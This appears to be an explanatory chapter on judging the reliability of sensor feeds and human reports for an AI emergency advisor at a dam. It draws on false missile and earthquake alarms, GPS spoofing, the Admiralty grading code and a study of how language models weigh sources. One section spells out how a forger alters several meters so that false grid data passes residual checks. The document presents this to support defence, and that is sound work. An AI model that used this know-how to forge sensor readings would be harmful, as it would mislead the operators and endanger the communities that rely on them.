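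### The 1979 missile warning

On 9 November 1979, the warning display at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles heading for North America. The sensors were working, but data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning computers.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House memos, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. Officers at two other command centres received some sensor data directly, so within sixty seconds they noticed that the warning did not fit with other information. The infrared satellites had detected no launches and the radars no missiles. Brown wrote that officers judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's own assessment. Ten fighters still took off, as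 did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not on board.

The other centres could make the check because they received data directly from the sensors. If they had received only the output of NORAD's computer, their screens would have shown the same false attack. An AI advisor that receives only processed data cannot make this kind of check, so staff at the dam need a way to read the gauge directly.

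Brown told Carter that staff could no longer connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD also built a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO. How the test data got through is less clear. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing software at the time, the simulated attack moved to the live display for reasons nobody could explain, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the precise failure could not be reproduced. Press reports at the time blamed a training tape that someone had loaded by mistake, and Forden and colleagues repeat that account, but the Archive calls it a distortion.

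The new rules addressed test data but not other causes of a false attack on the screen. The messages with the wrong digits went out seven months later, and the Pentagon blamed a failed 46-cent chip. Bomber crews started their engines, but commanders saw nothing unusual from the missile sensors and called off further action. According to GAO, NORAD had been testing its communication lines with blank attack warnings, which differed from real ones only in having zeros where the number of missiles would go, so one wrong digit could make a test message look like a real warning. NORAD switched to ordinary test messages and added programs to check that each outgoing message matched the data behind it.

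Brown found the 1979 alarm reassuring on the whole, because separate warning paths had led people to the right decision. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, is less confident. He argues that officials might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that night or if relations had been worse. The satellites would have detected a real missile test, so the second source might have seemed to confirm the false alarm.

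### The 1983 satellite alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, said the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest" (BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, 2013). The alert came at a tense time, three weeks after the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner (National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*).

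The likely cause was sunlight. Forden and colleagues infer that the satellite, the sun and the missile field in Montana had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor, which registered it as the glow of rocket exhaust. The satellite's low viewing angle was supposed to prevent false alarms from reflected light. Podvig, in *Russian Early-Warning System*, also reports that the software could not handle reflections from the sun, and that the system had been on combat duty only since 1982. If this is right, the five reported launches had a single cause, and the later four added very little evidence to the first.

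Petrov's second source was the radar operators, who told him they had registered no missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* describes the ground radar as more reliable than the satellites, but the radars could detect a warhead only once it rose above the horizon. According to Forden and colleagues, this gave up to 15 minutes of warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. The radars would therefore have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack, which weakens this check.

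Petrov relied more on his knowledge of how a war would start. He expected an American attack to involve a huge number of missiles, not five. He was also suspicious because the alert had passed all of the system's 28 or 29 checks so cleanly. Passing so many checks proves little if they all use the same satellite signal. He reported a malfunction, although he later put the odds that he was right at 50-50. He was convinced only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

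The next year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight could not blind both at once. It also changed the hardware and software to filter out reflections. Both satellites relied on the same physical principle, infrared sensing, but the second could still help because the cause of the false alarm depended on the satellite's position. The new angle would not have helped with a fault that both satellites shared, such as an error in common software.

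### The 2025 earthquake alert

At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert told people as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, almost 200 miles from the reported epicenter, to take cover from a Nevada earthquake that had not happened. Three of the five false readings behind the alert came from one communications fault, so the five stations had only three separate problems between them. If each problem had a one in a thousand chance of occurring in a given short period, five independent problems would coincide once in 10^15 such periods and three once in 10^9, a million times as often. One of the three was local noise, which USGS says often triggers stations in busy urban areas, although the signal is rarely large enough to cause concern.

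The second source, reports from police and other law enforcement agencies near the supposed epicentre, came only after the alert had gone out. The agencies reported no shaking, according to Coast FM's *'Drop and cover' earthquake alert turns out to be false alarm* (2025). This was strong evidence that the alert was false, since people close to a magnitude 5.9 earthquake would normally feel it.

Accounts differ on how long the correction took. Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, writes that USGS cancelled the alert several minutes later, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* reports that the correction took roughly an hour. The shorter time fits better with KQED's report of a quick cancellation and with Graff (2025), who wrote in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* that the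 earthquake disappeared from the USGS website moments after the alert.

ShakeAlert already had safeguards against such false signals, but USGS concluded that they were insufficient. In January 2026 it was working on changes to how the software recognises and processes false triggers, while keeping alerts extremely fast. The need for speed limits which checks it can add. Calling a sheriff's office takes minutes, and the shaking from a real earthquake would arrive first. But the software can check within moments whether other working stations nearby have recorded no shaking, because a magnitude 5.9 earthquake should shake them too. Taking cover unnecessarily does most people very little harm, so it is reasonable for ShakeAlert to act on seismometer data alone. A town deciding whether to evacuate usually has time to seek a second kind of evidence, and a wrong decision would do more harm.

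## Checking whether a sensor signal has been forged

A forger can choose readings that pass the checks meant to detect a failed gauge, so agreement between sensors is weaker evidence that their readings are genuine when one person could have altered all of them.

When two gauges with no shared fault both raised the alarm, the probability of a breach came to 78%. If there is also a 1% chance that someone forges both alarms on a night with no breach, that probability drops to about 42%. Because of the 1/a limit, adding more gauges that the same person can reach cannot raise it above about 50%.

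### Three meters that should add up

Suppose two streams join just above the town. Meter 1 measures the flow in the stream from the dam, meter 2 the flow in the other stream, and meter 3 the flow below the junction. The reading from meter 3 should equal the sum of the other two readings. The meters have small errors, so the program accepts a difference of up to 5 cubic metres a second.

| Case | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Gap | Result |
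|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine readings | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 | Accepted |
| Someone alters meter 1 | 130 | 20 | 50 | 100 | Flagged |
| Someone alters meters 1 and 3 | 130 | 20 | 150 | 0 | Accepted |

The same trick can hide a breach. If the true flows are 530, 20 and 550, subtracting 500 from the readings of meters 1 and 3 makes all three look like those of an ordinary night.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, showed that this weakness is general. A grid's control centre cannot measure everything it needs to know, so it works out the state of the grid from many meters, using the equation

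z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings and x is the list of unknown quantities, called the state. H is a table of numbers used to calculate what each meter should read for any state, and e is the list of the meters' errors. In the river example, x is the flow in the two streams, and H contains the rule that meter 3 reads their sum. The control centre finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those expected for x̂. If the residual is larger than a set limit, at least one reading is probably bad.

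A forger can get past this test by changing the readings exactly as a real change in the state would.

1. The forger picks a false change in the state, c, and adds Hc to the readings. In the table's last row, c is 100 for the first stream and 0 for the second, so Hc adds 100 to meters 1 and 3.
2. The best-fitting state moves from x̂ to x̂ + c.
3. The new residual is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c), which equals z − Hx̂, the same as before.

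Engineers already had methods for finding several related bad readings at once. But Liu and colleagues point out in the longer journal version, *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011), that those methods relied on the same residual test to detect that anything was wrong. When they simulated the attack on a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, altering the readings from 10 meters was usually enough to put a chosen error into one part of the state estimate.

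The defence is to secure enough meters to determine the state without the others. In the river example, staff can calculate both flows from any two of the three meters. If they secure two, a forger can alter only the third, and its reading will not match the other two. Staff must also secure each chosen meter's data link and the computer that stores its readings. In general, a network with n unknowns needs at least n secured meters, chosen so that together they determine every unknown. The test grid has about 300 unknowns, so staff would have to secure roughly a quarter of its meters.

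A town that cannot afford this can start by securing the meter that measures the quantity its decision depends on. If only meter 3 is secure, a forger can still make water appear to come from the wrong stream, but cannot hide the total amount heading for the town.

### How much a forger needs to know

The attack requires the forger to know H and be able to alter the right meters. Liu and colleagues concede that both are hard. Normally only the control centre has the grid's current layout, which changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns, and many meters are inside guarded substations. Experienced operators might also notice something odd. The attack uses a simplified, linear model that is less accurate for large grids.

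Later work has both weakened and strengthened these objections. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) considers a forger who learns the grid's parameters from measurements instead of knowing them in advance. Keeping the layout secret therefore protects less than it seems to, although the forger still needs access to the data. *AC False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2024) uses the more realistic nonlinear model, in which false readings must also satisfy the power-flow equations. The paper calls this the main obstacle for an attacker but proposes a way around it. Its test used a standard model grid, so it provides little evidence of how often such an attack would succeed against a real one.

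A river offers less protection of this kind. Anyone with a map can see that two streams join and their flows add up, so the town should rely on securing its meters.

### Satellite navigation and ship positions

Many of the clearest cases of forged sensor signals outside simulations come from satellite navigation. An AI advisor may use it to locate ambulances, rescue boats or the drone filming the dam. A receiver measures when signals arrive from several satellites. Each signal carries a navigation message, which the receiver uses to work out where the satellite was. The receiver then calculates its own position and the time from the arrival times and the messages.

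Most large ships broadcast their position by radio, through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The position normally comes from the ship's satellite receiver, so a false signal that fools the receiver also misleads everyone tracking the ship through AIS. Crews can also switch the broadcast off.

Jamming drowns out satellite signals with radio noise, while spoofing gives the receiver a false position or time. berthub.eu's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing, aka Galileo's Authentication Algorithm Part 3* argues that spoofing is far more dangerous, because a pilot who loses the signal can abandon a landing but a pilot with a false position may carry on. If the user detects the spoofing, its effect is much like that of jamming, because they know not to trust the receiver. The two are not always easy to tell apart, because some receivers report wildly wrong positions when jammed.

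GPS jamming and spoofing are now common near wars. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that after the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran, on 28 February 2026, ships' systems placed them at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. Windward, a shipping intelligence company, counted more than 1,100 affected ships that day. By 3 March, Lloyd's List Intelligence had logged 1,735 episodes of interference on 655 ships, each typically lasting three to four hours. In late September, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships in the region, was still reporting recurring interference in the Gulf (JMIC, 2026).

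The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) quotes a witness at a UK parliamentary hearing as saying that 970 ships a day were jammed in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026. That figure seems too high for the strait. UKMTO, the British office that collects reports from merchant ships, counts only about 1,450 full transits from 28 February to 6 August, or nine a day, in its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026). The count misses ships that were not broadcasting, but there were probably not hundreds of those a day. The witness may have meant the whole Gulf, or a different year.

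The Baltic region's governments told the UN's civil aviation agency that interference had affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025, according to TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace*. In April, it affected an average of 27.4% of flights. Poland reported 2,732 cases of jamming and spoofing in January 2025, up from about 1,900 in October 2023, according to the European Commission's *Observer* (2025). The problem continued in 2026. Poland's telecoms institute recorded major disruption on the country's north coast on 63% of days in August, according to Parsonson's *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country’s North Coast* (2026).

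Official figures for Baltic shipping are rarer. Rzeczpospolita's *Królewiec zgłusza sygnał GPS na wschodnim Bałtyku. Konsekwencje dla żeglugi* cites at least 60 cases of interference on ships in Estonian waters since the start of 2024. It also reports that the Finnish coast guard observes almost constant interference in the eastern Gulf of Finland, so 60 may be a large undercount. Many of these figures combine jamming with spoofing. They show that interference is common, but not how often a receiver reports a false position without anyone noticing.

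### Comparing the signal with other evidence

Comparing reported positions with a map can expose the crudest false ones, such as a tanker at an airport. Detecting a false position in open water, a few kilometres from the true one, requires other checks.

Aircraft carry inertial navigation systems, which calculate position from the aircraft's own movement without satellite signals, according to ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability*. If the satellite position suddenly jumps 5 kilometres and the inertial position does not, the satellite position is probably false. The inertial position drifts slowly, so this check is weaker against a false position that gradually moves away from the true one.

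A receiver with an accurate clock can detect a genuine signal that someone has recorded or relayed from elsewhere, because the signal arrives late. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a 3-kilometre detour delays the signal by ten microseconds. A clock accurate to one microsecond would show this delay, but a clock that drifts by more than ten microseconds would not.

The receiver can also check the strength and direction of the signals. Real satellite signals are very weak and come from all over the sky, while a forger's usually come from one transmitter nearby. berthub.eu describes a test with four receivers at the corners of a square. The receivers report four different positions when the signals are real, but the same position and slightly different times when the signals come from a single false transmitter. A receiver that uses several satellite systems can also detect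 when its GPS position changes but its position from China's BeiDou does not.

These checks can raise false alarms, because a signal that has bounced off a building can look forged. According to the article, most ordinary receivers will probably do little of this checking. Buyers of receivers for an AI advisor should therefore ask which checks the receivers run and whether they pass on the results. A receiver that outputs only a position gives the advisor no information for judging whether that position is reliable.

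Radar locates a ship or aircraft without relying on the position it reports. Estonian air traffic controllers follow aircraft with secondary radar and with a network of ground stations that compares when an aircraft's radio signals arrive. A controller told ERR that interference with satellite navigation does not affect their picture of air traffic (*GPS-i häireid on tulnud aina juurde, kuid lennuohutus siiani ei kannata*). For ships beyond the range of coastal radar, a satellite image can show whether a vessel was at the broadcast position when the image was taken, but it may not reveal which vessel it was.

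### What a valid signature proves

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, lets receivers check that a navigation message is genuine. The free service for this, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), became operational on 24 July 2025.

1. Galileo broadcasts the navigation message with a short code, calculated from the message and a secret key.
2. After a delay, it broadcasts the key.
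3. The receiver checks that the key belongs to a chain of keys that Galileo has digitally signed.
4. The receiver uses the key to calculate the code for itself. If the two codes match, the message came from Galileo and nobody has changed it.

Once a key is public, anyone can use it to make a valid code, so the receiver must reject messages that arrive after their key was published. To do this, it needs a clock that is within 30 to 300 seconds of Galileo's, depending on the mode, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*.

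A relayed copy of a genuine signal can pass this check because its message and code are genuine and a delay of ten microseconds is tiny compared with 30 seconds. That delay is still enough to make the position wrong. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) states that OSNMA authenticates the data but not the ranging (the measurement of distance from arrival times), and does not guarantee the position that a receiver calculates. The document also limits OSNMA to uses that do not affect human safety, unless certified or otherwise approved systems complement it, so an emergency service should not rely on OSNMA alone.

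In a field trial in Norway in September 2023, Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy, in *OSNMA*, tested a prototype receiver against several kinds of false signal. The receiver raised the alarm whenever the organisers had fabricated the navigation message or the authentication data. But when they rebroadcast genuine signals, it reported the messages it could check as authentic while its position was false. The prototype lacked an extra timing check that might have caught some of these copies. The three researchers work for a company that makes receivers, but that is little reason to doubt a result that shows a limit of the technology.

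Their other tests show why an advisor should separate "failed the check" from "could not be checked". Under open sky, the receiver could authenticate the messages 99.87% of the time and recorded no failed checks. Among tall buildings in central Calgary, the figure fell below 79%, almost entirely because the receiver lacked the data it needed. An advisor that treated every unverified message as a forgery would have discarded about a fifth of the genuine ones there.

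A second Galileo service is meant to authenticate the ranging signal too. Internal testing began in December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. In July 2026, the centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) still described the service as a future development.

An authentic message can also be wrong. Galileo authenticates messages even from satellites that it has marked as unhealthy. If a river gauge signs its readings, a valid signature on "4.2 metres" proves only that someone with the gauge's key signed that reading and that nobody changed it afterwards. If an intruder controls the gauge, or someone has moved its sensor, the gauge will put a valid signature on a false reading. Similarly, a valid signature on an image record does not prove that its content is true.

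After a breach, an attacker could also resend an earlier genuine reading as if it were new. The gauge should therefore sign the time and a serial number with each reading, and the advisor should reject readings that are old or repeated. To detect a compromised gauge, staff still need a second instrument that the same intruder cannot reach.

### What to do with a doubtful feed

An advisor can give a feed partial weight instead of fully trusting or ignoring it. An alarm from one of the two gauges below the dam, on its own, raises the probability of a breach from 1% to about 16%. Suppose staff learn that there is a 50% chance that someone else controls that gauge's feed. Assume that this person would be as likely to show an alarm as not, whether or not the dam has breached.

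| Gauge output | Probability of a breach if the feed is trustworthy | If there is a 50% chance that someone controls it | If the advisor ignores the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16% | 2.6% | 1% |
| No alarm | 0.05% | 0.4% | 1% |

The possibility of forgery brings both results closer to the prior. An alarm no longer justifies evacuation, which requires a 10% chance of a breach, but it still justifies sending the inspector, which requires 2%. A quiet gauge also becomes much less reassuring, and would be even less so if the forger's aim was to hide a breach.

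For a position, widening the uncertainty means drawing a larger circle on the map. If a rescue boat can travel at 10 metres a second and its last trustworthy position is five minutes old, it could be anywhere within 3 kilometres of that point. The advisor should show this circle instead of the latest reported position.

The advisor should turn to feeds that do not share the weakness. Finland's Border Guard has advised crews in the Gulf of Finland to fix their positions on nautical charts, and Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency has urged ships to make sure they can navigate without GPS. Katola (2026) reports in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* that interference disrupted a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio in November 2026. The plane climbed away, then landed on time after switching to another runway and direction.

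A fallback may be much less capable than the feed it replaces. Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told the parliamentary hearing that 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space, and that using maps and compasses instead would not be efficient. Some fallbacks also depend on satellites, though not obviously. The European Commission notes that power grids take their timing from satellite navigation and emergency services can depend on it. Staff should therefore check whether a backup radio link also depends on it.

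When the advisor loses a feed, it should not lower its standard of proof for the others. Otherwise, someone could jam a reliable source to make the advisor depend on a forged one. If the lost feed returns, the advisor should compare it with other sources before trusting it again. According to berthub.eu, a receiver is easier to spoof when it has lost its lock on the real satellites, which jamming can cause, so the advisor should be especially suspicious of a signal that returns after jamming.

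Interference alone does not show that anyone is targeting the town. Many jammers near the Baltic are meant to protect Russian sites from drones, and they also affect ships and airliners that are not their targets. The advisor should report only the failure and its effect on the estimate, for example: "Gauge 1 has failed its consistency check since 21:10. This estimate uses the camera and gauge 3 instead."

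An advisor should name the source of each figure it reports. UKMTO labels its counts of ships passing through Hormuz as based on AIS only. In September 2026, JMIC published two counts for the strait. Independent tracking data showed single-digit numbers of ships in both directions, while US naval data showed about 30 transits a day. An advisor that reported only the first count would have made the strait look much emptier than the navy's count suggested.

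## Grading reports and the people who send them

A resident who phones about the dam sends no digital signature, and staff may know nothing about her. Intelligence officers have the same problem with informants and patrols. Many of them use the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO forces later adopted. Every report gets a letter for its source and a number for its content. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, gives the US Army's wording:

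| Letter | Source | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

F and 6 are not the worst grades. They mean that nobody has grounds for a judgement, as with a first-time caller.

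The letter depends mainly on how often the source has been right before, and the number on how likely the statement is to be true given all the other information. Officers are supposed to judge the two separately, because a source's record doesn't determine whether a particular statement is true.

Grading the source and the content separately also keeps the source's reputation from being counted twice. Suppose other information puts the probability of a breach at 1%, and a report from the source has a likelihood ratio of 20. Together they give a probability of about 17%. But if an officer raises the content grade because he trusts the source, and a colleague then adds the source's reputation again, the ratio becomes 20 × 20 = 400 and the probability rises to about 80%.

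Three reports about the dam might get these grades:

| Report | Source | Content | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown resident phones to say the dam has gone | No record | Possible after two days of rain, but nothing else supports it | F3 |
| The operator's duty engineer writes that water is going over the spillway and the dam is holding | Usually right in the past | Fits the gauge readings | B2 |
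| A local account that has twice announced imaginary breaches posts that the road below the dam is under water | Often wrong | A road crew and a bus driver have each seen the same thing | D1 |

A filter that used only the letter grade would discard the third report, but the town needs to know about the road before it sends anyone down it.

### How consistently people use the grades

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied how officers used the code. According to *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems* (Ringel, Baker and colleagues, 1969), the study covered every message that two US Army divisions filed during seven days of a field exercise. Fewer than half of the intelligence reports had any grades. Of the grades that officers gave, 87% had the letter and number in matching positions (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were B2.

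A grade shared by three quarters of reports does little to sort them. The pattern may partly reflect that most of the reports deserved a good grade, since Ringel and colleagues mention that exercises rarely included ambiguous or deliberately deceptive messages. Irwin and Mandel, who study intelligence analysis, suggested in 2019 that graders also choose B2 because it marks a report as useful without making them look overconfident or uncritical.

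The army's researchers gave officers a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that led to a grade, but it improved neither speed nor accuracy. In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the school's model answer on the letter about one time in seven and on the number about half the time.

Samet tested what the grades meant to the people reading them. He gave 37 army captains the same tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, they estimated the probability that the enemy would attack a camp, based on a graded report. Their estimates averaged 81% for B2 and 60% for C3. They largely agreed on which grades were better, but not on what probability each grade implied. When they knew only that the source was "fairly reliable", their estimates ranged from 40% to 80%. If closing a bridge required a probability of 50%, some of them would close it and others would leave it open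 after reading the same report.

Only 10 of the 37 captains treated the letter and the number as independent. The others expected a good letter to come with a good number. That is reasonable, because reliable sources tend to send true reports, but it means the two grades carry less information than two separate judgements would. The captains gave the number more weight than the letter. When one report had the better letter and another the better number, they chose the one with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. In about a third of the comparisons, a captain's own probability estimates did not support his choice.

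A 2023 claim about the code has not held up well. Mandel, Irwin and two colleagues reported that analysts were less consistent when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), a team that also included Mandel, had 74 analysts and 175 nonexperts judge the same grades twice. They measured inconsistency differently because the earlier measure tended to give extreme ratings lower error scores. On the new measure, the analysts were least consistent when the letter and number agreed.

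In the same experiment, analysts' ratings depended on the wording of the question. They rated E1 information as more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but A5 as more trustworthy. A form for an AI advisor should therefore use the question "How likely is this statement to be true?" and avoid vaguer words such as "trustworthy".

Samet proposed replacing the two grades with one number, the probability that the report is true. This number would be based on all the available information, including the source's measured record. Of his 37 captains, 21 favoured a single scale.

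### Replacing the letter with a record

Suppose two volunteers, Ruth and Tom, each watch a road and report when it floods. Ruth's road rarely floods and Tom's often does.

| | Nights with a flood | Floods reported | Nights without a flood | False reports | Share of reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20 | 18 | 180 | 2 | 90% |
| Tom | 100 | 90 | 100 | 10 | 90% |

Ruth and Tom would get the same letter under the code, because 90% of each volunteer's reports were true. They also have the same hit rate, since each reported 90% of real floods. But Ruth reported a flood on only 1.1% of quiet nights, while Tom did so on 10%. Dividing the hit rate by this false-report rate gives a likelihood ratio of 81 for Ruth and 9 for Tom.

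If these rates also held for breach reports, a report from Ruth would raise the probability of a breach from 1% to 45%, and one from Tom would raise it to about 8%. The town's threshold is 10%, so it should evacuate if Ruth reports a breach but not if only Tom does.

The rates for reports about roads may not apply to reports about dams. Hardly anyone has a record of reporting dam breaches, so staff have to use records from the most similar events they can find, such as water going over a spillway, and treat the result as a rough estimate.

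Short records need a correction too. A volunteer with no false reports in 20 quiet nights appears to have a false-report rate of zero, which would make her reports infinitely strong evidence. A common correction is to add one to the number of false reports and two to the number of quiet nights. Her rate becomes 1/22, or 4.5%, and her likelihood ratio cannot exceed 22. The same correction lowers Ruth's ratio from 81 to about 52, and the probability of a breach after her report from 45% to about 35%.

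This grading works only if staff also log the nights when nothing happened. With a log of reports alone, they can calculate what share of the reports were true, but not how often a false report comes in on a night when nothing happened.

### When a good record misleads

A track record belongs to a person, but a message comes from an account or a phone, which someone else can use. Suppose there is a 10% chance that, on a night with no breach, someone takes over Ruth's account and announces one. False reports would then arrive from her account on about 11% of quiet nights instead of 1.1%. Her likelihood ratio would drop from 81 to about 8, and the probability of a breach after her message would be below 8%. Her years of careful reporting do not prevent this drop, because the intruder did not write those reports. Her record may also make her account a more attractive target.

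A source can also build up trust in order to deceive once. A contact might send 50 correct reports about minor floods and then a false one about the dam. An honest volunteer who is wrong 2% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting all 50 reports right, while a deceiver who checks every minor report carefully is almost certain to get them all right. A perfect record is nearly three times as likely from the deceiver as from the honest volunteer. If staff had thought there was a 1% chance that the contact was a deceiver, the perfect record should raise their estimate to about 2.7%.

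Correct reports about minor floods are weak evidence of honesty about the dam, because they are easy for a deceiver to send. Most people with good records are honest, and staff should still use the records, but they can set a maximum likelihood ratio for any single source, however good its record. If the maximum is 10, no single source can raise the probability of a breach from 1% to the 10% threshold, so the town will need other evidence as well.

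### Authenticating a live report

A dispatcher can make three checks in one short phone call.

1. Call back on a number that staff already hold or have looked up for themselves. A number given in the message may belong to the forger.
2. Ask for a detail that only a witness could give and that staff can check, such as which lights are on at the gatehouse. The question should not contain the answer, and the answer should not be online.
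3. Ask where the caller was standing and when. Staff can then check whether the dam is visible from that spot, and whether the caller saw the breach or heard about it from someone else.

The earlier call, which someone might forge 20% of the time, left the probability of a breach at 3.4%. Suppose 90% of honest callers would pass these checks but only 5% of forgers would. A call that passes would then arrive on 72% of nights with a breach and on about 3.9% of nights without one. The likelihood ratio rises from 3.4 to about 19, and the probability of a breach rises to about 16%, which is high enough to justify evacuating.

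If the caller fails, the probability falls to about 0.4%. But an honest caller may not answer during a flood because the line is down or she has left for higher ground, so staff should record "could not reach" separately from "gave a wrong answer".

Detail that staff cannot check is much weaker evidence. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an informant code-named Curveball said he had worked as a chemical engineer for an Iraqi biological weapons programme. He had fabricated his claims, but they were a significant part of the evidence used to justify the invasion.

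Authentication also has to establish whether a message is part of a drill. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. The US Federal Communications Commission found that a supervisor had started an unannounced drill by phoning the agency's warning officers and pretending to be from US Pacific Command. He played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the sentence "This is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert said he had heard that sentence but not the word "exercise". Colleagues who heard the same call understood that it was a drill. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones.

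A call back to Pacific Command would have exposed the mistake. A rule requiring a second officer to agree before the alert went out might have exposed it too, since others in the room knew it was a drill. The drill also used wording meant for a real attack, much as NORAD's simulated attack in 1979 looked real once it reached the live display. An AI advisor that summarised the Hawaii call as "missile incoming" would have repeated the officer's error. It should have kept both statements in its summary and flagged the contradiction.

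### How old the information is

A report from an honest witness can still be out of date, as TEMA's warning about the Nolichucky dam was by the next morning. An advisor should therefore store when someone saw the event as well as when the report arrived, because a repost can make an old observation look new.

How long an observation remains useful depends on how fast the situation can change. Suppose an inspector sees at 21:00 that the dam is still standing but water is flowing over the top. If a dam in this state has a 4% chance of failing in any hour, the probability that it has failed since she looked is 4% after one hour, 7.8% after two and 11.5% after three. It passes the 10% threshold for evacuation at about 23:35. After that, the town should no longer rely on her report as a reason to stay.

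By the same calculation, it is worth sending the inspector again once the probability of a breach passes 2%, which happens about half an hour after her last observation. On a dry day, when the failure rate is perhaps one in 100,000 an hour, the probability would stay below 10% for more than a year after she looked. A single expiry time for all reports would therefore be too long for some and too short for others.

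Some reports hardly go out of date. A confirmed report that a dam has broken is still true the next day. A report that the dam is about to fail goes out of date quickly, because by the next morning the dam has either failed or survived.

Maps, address lists and phone numbers also go out of date, though more slowly, and people tend to forget that these are observations. If a list still shows a care home at its old address, the bus will go to the wrong street. Each entry should include the date someone last checked it, and the advisor should show that date when a decision depends on the entry.

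### Whether language models weigh sources well

If the operator's message and a resident's post disagree, the language model summarising them must either report the conflict or give more weight to one of them. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested how 13 models weigh conflicting sources, using nearly 670,000 trials of three steps each.

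1. The researchers asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973.
2. They told the model that a particular news site gave a certain answer. This was the true figure multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3.
3. They asked the model for its answer again and measured how far it had moved.

The 132 news sites varied in popularity and in their existing reliability ratings. The researchers paired sites with claims at random, so they could measure the effect of the source separately from the effect of the claim.

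They judged the models by three rules, which they call axioms. A model should change its answer more for a more reliable source. It should also change its answer more when the source's claim is closer to the truth than its first answer. And it should keep a correct first answer when a source contradicts it. In a survey, 299 American users of language models generally endorsed all three rules.

| Axiom | What the researchers measured | Chance level | Range across the 13 models |
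|---|---|---|---|
| Source discernment | How often the model moved further for the more reliable of two sources | 50% | 51% to 52% |
| Truth discernment | How often it moved further for the more helpful of two claims | 50% | 40% to 55% |
| Correct defence | How often it kept a correct answer | 50% | 53% to 92% |

The models did barely better on source discernment than if they had ignored the site's name. They responded about twice as much to a site's popularity as to its reliability, but both effects were tiny. Their correlations with how far a model moved were 0.07 and 0.03 respectively, where 1 would be a perfect match. When a model changed an initially wrong answer, it moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it (22.1% of all trials against 21.3%).

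The truth axiom is hard to apply in an emergency. A model can favour true claims only if it already has some information about the answer, and training data can't show whether a dam is standing tonight. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models made the best use of outside claims on the question sets where their first answers were already most accurate. An advisor in an emergency needs to use outside claims well where its own first answers are poor, so it depends more on source discernment. Larger and newer models did better on the other two axioms but not on source discernment.

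All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, with GPT-5 among the newest. Current models may do better, but anyone buying an advisor should test this. The trials used short statements of the form "this site said the answer is 40", not whole documents. Results were similar when the researchers told two of the models that the claim came from a web search.

Asking a model to rate the source's reliability before answering improved source discernment. The models' ratings correlated moderately with the established ones (0.41), and their answers followed their own ratings to a similar degree (0.46). But the correlation between real reliability and how far their answers moved was still only 0.089, because the ratings contained errors and the models didn't fully apply them. Telling models to treat the task as Bayesian updating also improved source discernment, but it made them change their answers too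 much and abandon more correct ones.

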